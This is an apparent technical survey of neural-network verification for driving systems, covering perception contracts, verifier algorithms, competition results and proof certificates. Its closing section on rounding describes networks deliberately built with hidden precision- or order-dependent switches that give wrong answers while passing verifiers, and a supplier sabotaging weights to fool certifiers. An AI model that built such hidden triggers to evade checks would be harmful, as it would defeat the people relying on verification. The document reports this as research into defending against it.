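An emergency braking system has to stop the car for a pedestrian. This is not especially hard to state as a property of the world. Q might be "if a pedestrian is in the car's path within 40 metres, the system reports one within a fifth of a second". But nobody can write down the encoder e, which would have to describe how a street, with its light, rain, coats and umbrellas, becomes an array of pixels. For the cross-wind car, e was one line of arithmetic. Without e, nobody can derive R. Daggitt and colleagues accept that Vehicle does not easily apply to vision.

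For emergency braking, Seshia instead uses a specification for the whole car, which must always stay more than Δ from any object. This also helps to separate the network's harmful mistakes from its harmless ones, since misclassifying an image matters only if the car then comes too close to something. Seshia and co-workers replaced the network with a simpler function, used the system-level analysis to guide a search for misclassified images, and found both a harmless mistake and a real hazard. Their method searches for counterexamples, and a proof would also need a model of the camera's output.

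*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses another neural network as that model. A simulated car approaches a stationary obstacle and must stop before reaching it. One network estimates the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel image, and another sets the brakes twenty times a second. For the proof, the generator network replaces the camera and produces an image for any given distance. The whole loop is then arithmetic that verifiers can analyse.

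Akinwande and colleagues divided the starting states, with distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second, into 10,000 cells. On a greyscale version of the problem, using a generator from earlier work, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found a crash in each of the other 3,464. This took 1,043 hours on a high-end graphics processor. Most of the crashes have little to do with the networks, because from nearly a third of the starting states the car can't stop in time even at the model's maximum braking of 7.93 metres per second squared. A customer would want a precondition that excludes those states.

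The generator is the weak point. The complete result is for the greyscale images, which score only 0.449 for structural similarity to the simulator's own frames, where 1 means identical. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which tests a verifier on the same benchmark, keeps the generator's four random inputs within 0.01 of zero, so the images also vary very little. Akinwande and colleagues built a better generator for colour images, which scores 0.823 and has inputs that represent physical conditions such as lighting. With it, they have proved 4,677 cells safe and found crashes in 3,498, but 1,825 are still undecided, nearly all because the procedure has not reached them yet.

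The more accurate network was also harder to verify. In about ten hours of computing, the procedure proved 120 cells for a network with an average distance error of 0.38 metres, but only 10 for a larger one with an error of 0.17 metres. No formal guarantee connects either generator to the camera it replaces, and that camera is itself simulated. The obstacle is also always present, so the network only has to estimate its distance, not detect whether a pedestrian is there.

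### Contracts and measured errors

An alternative is to split the argument between perception and control. In an assume-guarantee contract, each component guarantees something about its output as long as certain assumptions about its input hold. The cross-wind car already relies on such a guarantee, that its sensor is never off by more than 0.25. If a camera and a lane-finding network replaced that sensor, the existing proofs about the road and the steering network would remain valid, and the only new difficulty would be showing that the replacement's error stays within that bound.

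Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, give the general definition. A perception contract M assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of outputs that perception may produce. For a safe region K, it must meet two conditions:

- Conformance: for every x in K, under all the light and weather conditions that the contract covers, the actual output lies in M(x).
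- Correctness: for every x in K, if the controller receives any output in M(x), the next state is also in K.

If both conditions hold, a car that starts in K stays there. Correctness is an ordinary proof obligation, and researchers have met it for systems such as lane keeping. They check conformance only against data, because nobody has a usable description of how light and weather affect the output.

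*Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) points out that the definition can look circular, because the contract has to hold in every state the car reaches, and those states depend on perception. Fixing K in advance avoids the circularity, for the same reason that the induction worked for the cross-wind car.

Miao and colleagues also use the idea while the car is driving. Given a perception output, a second network estimates which true states could have produced it, and the controller acts on the riskiest. They tried this on 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios in which the original system became unsafe. The method kept 33 safe and lengthened the corrected trips by 2.8% on average. They attribute the failures in the other 12 to violations of conformance, the half of the contract that nobody had proved.

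One can also measure the perception error and use a bound on it as an assumption in the proof. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, treat the perception output as the true quantity plus an error. To bound the error, they record N errors, sort them from smallest to largest, choose a tolerated failure rate α, and take the error in position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 recorded errors and α = 0.05, this is the 95th smallest. The next error will be no larger than that with a probability of at least 95% if it comes from the same source as the recorded ones. Assuming the bound holds, a reachability tool then computes a set containing every state the system can reach.

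This makes the conclusion a probability, which has to cover a whole journey. The simplest method divides the allowed failure probability, α, among the time steps. For 100 steps and α = 0.05, each step gets 0.0005, which requires at least 1,999 recorded errors per step. With exactly 1,999, the bound is the largest of those errors. Bounds that loose quickly make a proof useless. Geng and colleagues tighten them by giving different regions of the state space their own bounds, since a camera image may blur at high speed but not at low speed. They applied this method to a standard simulation of a car climbing a hill using camera images, and to a tenth-scale racing car with a laser scanner.

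Demonstrating a small failure rate takes a lot of data, even with better methods. The rule needs N to be at least 1/α − 1, so a failure rate of one journey in a million requires 999,999 recorded journeys. A measured bound also covers only a fixed number of steps, whereas the theorem about the cross-wind car covered journeys of any length. The bound no longer holds if the new journeys differ from the recorded ones, for instance because the car has moved to a snowier city. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) therefore proposes verifying a probabilistic model first and then testing whether the model fits the place of deployment.

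Error bounds suit distances and angles better than pedestrians, because a pedestrian the detector misses has no estimated position to measure an error against. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, explain that when a pedestrian is missing from the car's internal list of objects, the later reasoning can be formally correct about a world that doesn't exist. A contract therefore has to bound how often misses happen. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, do this separately for each situation. Rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night make eight situations, each with its own estimated failure probability and a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. They tested the method on an object detector, with detailed results for people, and found weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single overall failure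 rate concealed. However, every further yes-or-no condition doubles the number of situations, and combining the contracts of several components is still future work.

The approaches are compatible. A system-level formula defines failure, a contract specifies how good the supplier's perception component has to be, and measurement provides evidence that it is good enough. This arrangement is probably also the easiest to use commercially, because one company can promise an error bound and another can test it. But the claim that the component meets its contract rests on data. The data support it, sometimes well, but nobody has discharged that part of the proof obligation.

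### Who writes the specifications

All of this assumes that someone has written P, Q and the contracts, but for perception they often haven't. In *The missing link* (2021), Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues found that safety cases for automated driving stated requirements for the whole vehicle but lacked the argument connecting them to the performance of a perception component. They proposed a template for that argument. An engineer quoted in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) described companies' existing high-level metrics as "very different from the traditional understanding of the specification".

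Zheng and colleagues still list a "specification bottleneck" as the first challenge for the field in 2026. Safety requirements are scattered across regulations, accident reports, operating procedures and the unspoken expectations of experts. Even "maintain a safe distance" has no precise meaning until someone specifies the speed, the road surface and the measurement uncertainty.

Language models could help, since most of this material is text. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) describes a three-stage pipeline. A language model extracts individual requirements from a document, selects those that a verifier could check against the system model, and translates them into queries for UPPAAL, a model checker for timed systems. The pipeline reliably filtered out the unverifiable requirements and produced correct queries,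 but it was tested on only three physical systems, and a broader evaluation is still to come.

Zheng and colleagues would treat every such draft as a candidate that software should check for consistency and compare with how the system behaves, and that people should review. They worry that a well-formed formula may misstate the requirement, leave out an important exception or add an assumption that the physical system does not support.

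A successful proof does not remove this worry. *VerusEval* (2026), a study of model-written specifications for programs written in Rust, points out that a specification can still pass verification if it omits a constraint, excludes valid inputs or is trivially true. Its evaluation of 13,716 generated results therefore includes a separate test for trivial specifications. Human review does not fully remove the worry either. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) warns that even experts may overlook subtle errors, and people also write requirements they turn out not to want, as the ACAS Xu engineers did with Property 2.

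For a physical system, a single word can make the formal specification wrong. Suppose a model translates "the car must stop for pedestrians" into "whenever the system detects a pedestrian, the car stops before reaching them". This formula is easy to check because "detects" refers to a variable in the software. But a car with its camera covered detects no pedestrians, so it satisfies the formula even if it hits one. The original requirement covers every pedestrian who is present, detected or not, so checking it also means dealing with the problem of perception.

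An easy way to expose such errors is to try the draft on a system that everyone agrees is unsafe, like the car with the taped camera. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) applies a similar idea to software, with a benchmark of 1,403 correct and incorrect programs for 500 programming-contest problems. The benchmark is designed to reveal whether a model that sees a faulty program writes a specification that fits the fault. Contest problems have known right answers, but before a specification for a braking system can be tested this way, engineers and regulators have to agree on which behaviour is unsafe.

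## How a verifier proves a property of a network

A typical small query for a verifier comes from Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*. A network for adaptive cruise control takes the car's speed, its speed relative to the vehicle ahead and the distance between them, and returns an acceleration. The property is that for speeds from 0 to 50, relative speeds from −50 to 50 and distances from 0 to 150, the acceleration stays between −3 and 1. (The sentence that explains the formula gives the range as −1 to 3. That is a different property, and no verifier could tell which one they meant.)

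The network has 30 rectified linear units (ReLUs), each of which computes max(0, z). That is too many to work through by hand, but two are enough to show the method.

### Two units

Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and this network:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
y = h₁ + h₂

The obligation is that y ≤ 1 for all allowed inputs. This is obvious to a person who notices that y is the distance between x₁ and x₂. Such shortcuts rarely exist for trained networks, so a verifier starts by calculating the range of values each quantity can take. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of h₂, so y lies between 0 and 2.

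This method, interval bound propagation, is sound, since y never exceeds 2, but the bound is too weak to prove the obligation. For y to reach 2, x₁ would have to be both 1 more and 1 less than x₂. The method includes this impossible case because it bounds h₁ and h₂ separately.

Splitting the problem into two cases solves this. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₁ = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1, and h₂ = 0, so y ≤ 1. If x₁ < x₂, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1, so again y ≤ 1. Every input belongs to one of the two cases, so this proves the property.

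If the obligation had been y ≤ 0.9, splitting could not have proved it, because the inputs 1 and 0 give y = 1. Most tools therefore also search directly for counterexamples. They typically try some sample inputs, then adjust them step by step to bring the output closer to a violation.

### Straight lines instead of intervals

A verifier can also prove y ≤ 1 without splitting, if it keeps track of how h₁ and h₂ depend on the inputs. The graph of max(0, z) has a bend at zero. For z between −1 and 1, it never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2, so:

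h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2
h₂ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2

When we add these, the inputs cancel and leave y ≤ 1.

Linear relaxation bounds each ReLU function, max(0, z), between two straight lines. If z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, the line u(z − l)/(u − l) lies on or above the function's graph over that range, and any line αz with α between 0 and 1 lies on or below it. A verifier can substitute these bounds backwards through the layers until only the network's inputs are left, much as Hoare's assignment rule works backwards through a program, but with inequalities instead of equations.

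Relaxation can also fall short. Suppose the output is w = x₂ + h₁, which equals the larger of the two inputs and so never exceeds 1. The line for h₁ gives w ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which can be as large as 1.5. If we split on the sign of x₁ − x₂, then w is exactly x₁ in one case and exactly x₂ in the other, and both are at most 1. These are the upper bounds that each method gives:

| Method | Bound on y | Bound on w |
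|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2 | 2 |
| Intervals with a case split | 1 | 2 |
| Straight lines | 1 | 1.5 |
| Straight lines with a case split | 1 | 1 |

### Branch and bound

The strongest verifiers combine the two ideas in a procedure called branch and bound:

1. Compute bounds for the whole input region, and stop if they prove the property.
2. Otherwise, look for a counterexample, and stop if there is one.
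3. Otherwise, split the problem into two smaller cases and repeat the procedure on each.

The property holds once every case has a proof. In practice the search often ends earlier, when time runs out.

A tool can split on the sign of a unit, as above, or on the inputs. Cutting the square of inputs into four quarters also proves y ≤ 1 with intervals alone, because in two of them h₁ and h₂ are both at most 0.5, and in the other two either h₁ or h₂ is always zero. Splitting inputs works well for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs. A small colour image has 3,072 inputs, and halving the range of each once would create 2³⁰⁷² boxes, so for images the tools mostly split on units.

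A network with n ReLUs has 2ⁿ combinations, which is four for the two-unit network, about a billion for the cruise control and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for an ACAS Xu network. A verifier usually has to check far fewer cases. In the two-unit network, h₁ and h₂ are never both positive, which rules out one of the four combinations. A unit whose input range doesn't include zero needs no split, and a single good bound can settle an enormous number of combinations at once.

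The ACAS Xu results show how much this helps. In 2017, some queries took days and five never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries within a limit of 116 seconds per query. The property held in 139 and failed in 47.

Once every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, the network is a linear function, and linear programming gives an exact answer. Branch and bound is therefore complete for ReLU networks with linear preconditions and postconditions, at least in exact arithmetic, but it may take a long time.

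### NP-completeness

Singh and colleagues credit Katz and colleagues with the main theoretical result, that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. More exactly, it is NP-complete to decide whether a counterexample exists. This problem is in NP because a correct "yes" is easy to check. Once we know which units are positive at the counterexample, the network becomes linear and the rest of the check is quick. "Complete" means that every other problem in NP can be translated into this one.

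3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "a or b or not c". In the translation to a network, each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit max(0, c − a − b) equals 1 if this clause is false and 0 if it is true, so a network can count the false clauses by adding up one such unit per clause. Inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, but a − max(0, 2a − 1) is zero only when a is 0 or 1, so a second output can rule those values out. An input with no false clauses and no in-between values exists exactly when the original problem has a solution. Edoardo Manino built a set of test queries for the competition this way. A problem with v variables and m clauses becomes a network with a single hidden layer of m + 2v units.

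A verifier that settled every query in time polynomial in the size of the network would therefore solve 3-SAT and every other problem in NP in polynomial time. Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect, no such verifier exists, and every complete verifier will be slow on some networks.

The theorem describes only the worst case, so it doesn't imply that the networks engineers train are hard to verify. In 2026, four tools settled all 100 of Manino's queries, which had up to 100 variables and a time limit of about 100 seconds each. The theorem also doesn't apply to verifiers that may give up. Interval bounds take only a few times as long to compute as running the network, but the answer is often "don't know".

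The difficulty of a proof depends on how the network is constructed as well as what it computes. A tool called ReluSplitter rewrites a network into one that gives the same output for every input but has more units with an undecided sign, which makes the proof harder. In 2026, two tools still settled all 120 queries in the ReluSplitter benchmark, while others settled fewer than half.

### Four kinds of verifier

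Marabou builds on SMT solvers, and its predecessor is the program that Katz and colleagues used on ACAS Xu. It treats the network and the negated property as a set of linear constraints plus the ReLU conditions and searches for a solution. When the linear constraints alone don't determine whether one exists, it splits a ReLU into its two linear cases. If a case has no solution, then by the Farkas lemma some weighted sum of its linear constraints is a contradiction. In the case x₁ ≥ x₂, for example, a counterexample to y ≤ 1 would need x₁ − x₂ > 1, but adding x₁ ≤ 1 and −x₂ ≤ 0 gives x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues use this lemma to check Marabou's proofs independently. Marabou does not appear in the competition results for 2025 or 2026, so its current speed is hard to compare.

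α,β-CROWN, which won in both years, relies on straight-line bounds. The α is the slope of the line below each undecided ReLU. The tool adjusts all the slopes by gradient steps, as in training, until the final bound is as tight as it can make it. The β lets the bounds use the assumption behind a case split. In the case x₁ ≥ x₂, for instance, x₂ − x₁ is at most 0, but the ranges of the inputs alone give only 1. Since x₁ − x₂ is not negative in this case, adding β times it to an upper bound is always safe, and β = 1 brings the bound down to 0. The calculations are mostly matrix arithmetic, so a graphics processor can handle many cases at once.

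PyRAT uses zonotopes, which express every quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. It would write x₁ as 0.5 + 0.5a and x₂ as 0.5 + 0.5b. Both h₁ and h₂ depend on a and b, with opposite signs, and each ReLU adds a new unknown, c or d, for its approximation error. Adding h₁ and h₂ cancels a and b, leaving y = 0.5 + 0.25c + 0.25d, which lies between 0 and 1. PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks.

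NNV computes the set of values that each layer can produce, using shapes called star sets whose boundaries are defined by linear inequalities. In its exact mode, it cuts a shape in two wherever the input to a ReLU changes sign. The square of inputs becomes two triangles, and each yields outputs from 0 to 1. An engineer can then see every input that violates a property, instead of just one. But the number of pieces can double at each ReLU, so NNV tries sampling and looser approximations first. Its statistical mode, which is related to the conformal prediction that Geng and colleagues used, gives only probabilistic guarantees.

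### Results of the competition

The main track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 3,373 queries about 467 networks in 24 benchmarks. The organisers ran each tool on a rented cloud machine, usually with a single graphics processor. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 queries (94%), PyRAT 2,679 (79%) and NNV 1,991 (59%). The year before, α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 queries, about 95% of a smaller and probably easier set (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025).

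Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created in two months with an AI coding agent, came second in 2026 with a score of 3,108. α,β-CROWN's own team had proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, which could have biased the ranking, so Vibecheck's result also offers some reassurance.

"Settled" includes counterexamples, which made up more than a third of α,β-CROWN's total and are much easier to find than proofs. Konstantin Kaulen entered a deliberately simple tool, SuperSimple, that searches for counterexamples and then tries straight-line bounds without branching. It found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs for α,β-CROWN.

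The overall percentages also hide large differences between benchmarks. These are α,β-CROWN's results on seven of them:

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Time limit | Proved | Counter-example | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | the ten properties | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | same class throughout a box | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | local robustness | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
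| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | local robustness | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | local robustness | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with mostly two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | local robustness | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | local robustness | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is nearly two thousand times larger than the transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled every VGG-16 query. Some of those queries allow only one pixel to change in an input of 150,528 values. The transformers multiply varying quantities together, which straight lines approximate badly, and their benchmark leaves out images that a basic method can already verify. Progress has also been uneven. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN settled 129 of 200 queries in 2025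 and 160 in 2026, but its count on the transformers fell from 125 to 123.

No tool proved robustness for any traffic-sign query. The results are much better for an industrial benchmark that Collins Aerospace proposed. Its networks predict the remaining life of aircraft parts and have between 60,000 and 262,000 parameters. The properties include robustness, monotonicity and expected output ranges, and seven tools settled all 62 queries.

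The largest openly available language models have about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and more than ten million times as many as the transformers in the table. Those transformers have two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component, layer normalisation, with a simpler one. Large language models have dozens of layers and run again for every word or part of a word they produce. Existing proofs about transformers cover far smaller systems or much narrower questions.

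Of the networks in the competition, the sentence classifiers come closest to handling language. They are meant to recognise, for example, when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and verification covers only the small classifier that takes those numbers as input. For each query, the verifier checks whether the classifier gives the right answer throughout the smallest box that contains the lists of numbers for a sentence and its rewordings. The classifier fails this test for 61% of the boxes. It is unclear how much these failures matter, since a counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any sentence (the embedding gap).

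### Wrong answers

The competition deducts as many points for a wrong answer as it awards for fifteen right ones. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer, for a total of 1,135. Agate, a new tool, gave 955 of them, which its author attributes to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which combines bounds with techniques from SAT solvers, gave 94, and α,β-CROWN gave one. PyRAT, NNV and Vibecheck gave none. The total includes violations reported without a valid counterexample, so not all of the wrong answers are false proofs.

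One benchmark in the 2025 competition had a planted counterexample in each of its 50 queries, so any reported proof was probably due to a bug. NeuralSAT reported 12 proofs and CORA, a zonotope-based tool from Munich, reported 18. Both tools received points for these proofs under the organisers' strict rule, which allowed no rounding error when they reran a counterexample. When Kaulen and colleagues tolerated differences of up to a millionth, the two tools' error counts rose by exactly 12 and 18. Under the strict rule, the organisers also credited NNV with 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN with 29 counterexamples on the 200 CIFAR-100 queries. These results cannot all be right, because they add up to more than 200. The organisers revised the rules for 2026.

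A competition can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. In 2026 the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, 77 more than any other tool. The benchmark's designers had already removed the images for which they found a counterexample, so a program that always answered "proved" would probably have scored the same. ACT also gave wrong answers on two other benchmarks, and it proved only 35 CIFAR-100 queries, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. Its transformer result therefore needs independent confirmation.

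### Training a network so that proofs are easier

Developers can also make a network easier to verify through certified training, which uses the verifier's own bounds. For each training example, it computes a bound, for instance with intervals, on the worst output that any small change to the input could cause, then adjusts the weights to improve that bound. This tends to keep the intervals narrow and leave fewer ReLUs with an undecided sign. Adversarial training, which adds altered examples on which the network currently fails, makes the network more robust but not necessarily easier to prove robust.

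The two-unit network shows why this can reduce accuracy. The obligation is y ≤ 1, but the network's interval bound is 2. Training could lower the bound to 1 by halving both output weights, so that y = 0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂. Intervals would then prove the obligation at once, but the network would return half the distance between its inputs. The original network already met the obligation, so the training would make its output less accurate only to compensate for a loose bound.

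Kaulen measured this trade-off on six image classifiers. He trained them with a mix of adversarial loss and interval loss, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. In Ladner and colleagues' table of the results, certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and on which it is proven robust. A change of 2/255 means two of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

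| Images and permitted change | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

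Networks trained only for accuracy classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Training for changes of 2/255 lowers this to about 84%. Training the normal network for 8/255 makes the proofs easier and cuts timeouts by four fifths, but it lowers accuracy by another 26 percentage points. The classifier then gets more than two images in five wrong, which few customers would accept, and a change of 8/255 is still barely visible.

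Timeouts also limit what developers can learn from such comparisons. On CIFAR-10 with changes of 2/255, the wide network has lower certified accuracy than the normal network, but more than twice as many timeouts. If every image that timed out on the wide network were robust, its certified accuracy would be 74.6%, compared with at most 72.6% for the normal network. The wide network may therefore be more robust, but the verifier could not settle the question. The 2,994 timeouts across the six networks took about 35 days of computing without producing an answer.

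Small controllers seem to avoid this trade-off, or at least face it less sharply. The cersyve benchmark in the 2026 competition includes networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs, along with models of the systems they control. The property must hold for every state within fixed bounds, so nobody has to choose sample points or an ε. Each control task has one network from the initial training and one after further fine-tuning. Three tools settled all 12 queries, proving the property in six and disproving it in six, as one would expect if fine-tuning had repaired every network.

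## Certificates and what still has to be trusted

When a verifier reports that a property fails, it also supplies an input that anyone can run through the network to see the violation. When it reports that no counterexample exists, the user has no input to run and has to trust a large program that was written for speed and usually rounds its arithmetic. The wrong answers at VNN-COMP show that such programs have bugs.

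Proving a mature verifier correct is close to infeasible, according to *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* by Desmartin, Isac and colleagues. Instead, the verifier can record the reasons for its verdict in a certificate, which a much smaller program can check without repeating the search.

### A certificate for the two-unit network

The proof that y ≤ 1 in the two-unit network already contains a certificate. In the case x₁ ≥ x₂, adding the input bounds x₁ ≤ 1 and −x₂ ≤ 0 ruled out a violation. The sum uses each bound once, so the certificate for this case is the pair of multipliers (1, 1). A checker only has to multiply, add and compare, however the verifier found the multipliers. If the verifier supplied (2, 1) instead, the sum would be 2x₁ − x₂ ≤ 2, which doesn't contradict the violation, and the checker would reject the certificate.

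To state Farkas' lemma in general, write the constraints, including the supposed violation, as Ax ≤ b. Then either some x satisfies them all, or there is a list of multipliers λ that meets three conditions, which *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives as the checker's whole task:

- λ ≥ 0, since multiplying by a negative number would reverse an inequality
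- λᵀA = 0, so that all the variables cancel
- λᵀb < 0, so that what remains is a false statement about numbers

For example, assuming a violation of at least 0.01 adds the row x₂ − x₁ ≤ −1.01. Adding the three rows, each with a multiplier of 1, cancels the variables and leaves 0 ≤ −0.01, which is false. The same multipliers work for any positive number in place of 0.01, so y can't exceed 1.

The case x₁ < x₂ has the same certificate with the inputs swapped. The certificate for the whole property is therefore a tree, with the case split at the root and a list of multipliers at each of the two leaves. The checker also has to confirm that the cases cover every input, because a verifier that omitted a case could still produce valid multipliers for the rest.

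The tree grows with the number of splits, exponentially in the worst case. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) explain in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* why better engineering may never fully solve this. A counterexample is always short, but if every true property of a ReLU network had a certificate of polynomial size, NP would equal coNP. Most computer scientists doubt that the two are equal, but the question is still open.

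### From Marabou's certificates to a proved checker

Isac and colleagues added certificates to Marabou, and knew of no earlier network verifier that produced them. They tested four properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Marabou found no counterexample to exist for 113 of the 180 queries. The certificates for these had more than 1.46 million leaves in total, each a case that Marabou claimed was impossible. The checker rejected 77 leaves, 55 of them in a single query. An SMT solver, cvc5, then proved in under 20 seconds each that all 77 cases were impossible. The errors in Marabou's proofs, probably caused by rounding, therefore did not make its verdicts wrong.

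Recording the certificates added 5.7% to the running time on average. This leaves out part of the overhead, because Isac and colleagues had to switch off the parts of Marabou that could not yet produce proofs of their steps. Marabou also simplified each query before it began recording, and the certificates do not cover that simplification.

The first checker was a C++ program that nobody had proved correct. Desmartin and colleagues rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover, and proved that whenever the checker accepts a tree, the query has no solution. The new checker also uses exact arithmetic. The theorem takes the query, a list of equations and bounds, as given, so the code that turns a network file into that list is still in the trusted base, as is Imandra.

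Desmartin and colleagues tried the Imandra checker on 456 certificates, all smaller than 5 megabytes, for networks with 137 and 32 ReLUs, and it accepted all of them. Marabou took about 5.5 seconds per query on average, and the C++ checker took at most 0.03 seconds, but the Imandra checker took about 25. Checking a certificate in Imandra was therefore more than four times slower than Marabou's original search, which defeats much of the purpose of having a certificate. They attribute the slowness partly to exact arithmetic and partly to storing long, mostly empty vectors as lists. Better data structures could help with the second problem.

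Large certificates are harder to fix. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose proving the property for a smaller, simplified network instead. The certificate then combines a proof that the small network has the property with a proof that its possible outputs include all those of the original. For instance, one could simplify the two-unit network by dropping h₂ and adding its whole range, 0 to 1, to the output. The second proof holds because that range includes every true value of h₂. But the simplified output can reach 2, so the first proof fails for y ≤ 1 and the method has to restore some detail. For y ≤ 2, it would succeed without restoring any. Elboher and colleagues expect smaller certificates, but in 2025 they had not yet measured any.

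Faster verifiers could in principle supply similar evidence. α,β-CROWN's bounds are valid for any permitted choice of its slopes and multipliers, so a checker could recompute the bound exactly from their final values. However, *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) warns that newer solvers with probabilistic guarantees lack certificates, as Marabou once did.

### Rounding

Even a perfect checker proves something only about an idealised network that computes without rounding. With rounding, a result can depend on the precision and order of the operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 is rounded to 2²⁴. In 64-bit arithmetic it gives 1, and reordering it as 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both.

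In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used sums like this to build hidden switches into a network that recognises handwritten digits, so that it behaved normally under some conditions and gave wrong answers under others. One version was right on 98.11% of test images in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another version's accuracy depended on the order of addition, which the software library determines. On a graphics processor running PyTorch, it scored 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

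Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers on these networks, some in several configurations. All of them missed both the switch that depended on precision and the hardest of the three that depended on order, although the latter never activated in the eight environments they tried. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not have helped. For the precision switch, the idealised network is well behaved, so a certificate for that network would be valid.

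These networks were built to deceive, so they don't show how often rounding makes the verdict on an ordinary network wrong. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) gives the best evidence on that. The certifier it tests has its own machine-checked proof and uses exact arithmetic. It bounds how fast the network's scores can change as the image changes, and certifies an image as robust if, by that bound, no change within the permitted distance could erase the winning score's lead.

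For three image classifiers, Murray easily found false certificates, but only for changes of about two millionths or less, which are far too small to matter. At the distances normally used to certify these networks, a search of the certified test images found none.

Murray then sabotaged the networks by adding a constant of a million or more to every unit in the last hidden layer and cancelling it in the output. In exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. But near a million, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 1/16 apart, so rounding destroys much of the detail before the cancellation. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images. For 24 of these, Murray found a permitted change to the image that altered the classifier's answer. On the other two networks, the search refuted 2.5% and 7.9% of the certificates, and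 it may have missed others.

Rounding rarely seems to invalidate a verification result for an honestly trained 32-bit network, but a supplier who controls the weights can exploit it. This is a problem for certificates because the main reason to ask for one is that the supplier might not be honest.

Murray's new certifier accounts for rounding error by bounding it and requiring the winning score to lead by that much more. It approves nothing on the sabotaged networks. The share of certified images falls from 95.7% to 95.5% on the ordinary digit classifier, and from 46.1% to 18.9% on CIFAR-10. Using measurements from a more precise run of the network raises the CIFAR-10 share to 33.0%. Each check takes a few milliseconds. The method certifies nothing at 16-bit precision, which companies often use to save memory.

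The new certifier also has parts that must be trusted without proof. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, taking some standard facts about matrices as axioms, but the program that runs is about 2,000 lines of unproved Python. The certifier also assumes a particular style of rounding, which TensorFlow's 32-bit mode doesn't follow because it replaces the tiniest numbers with zero.

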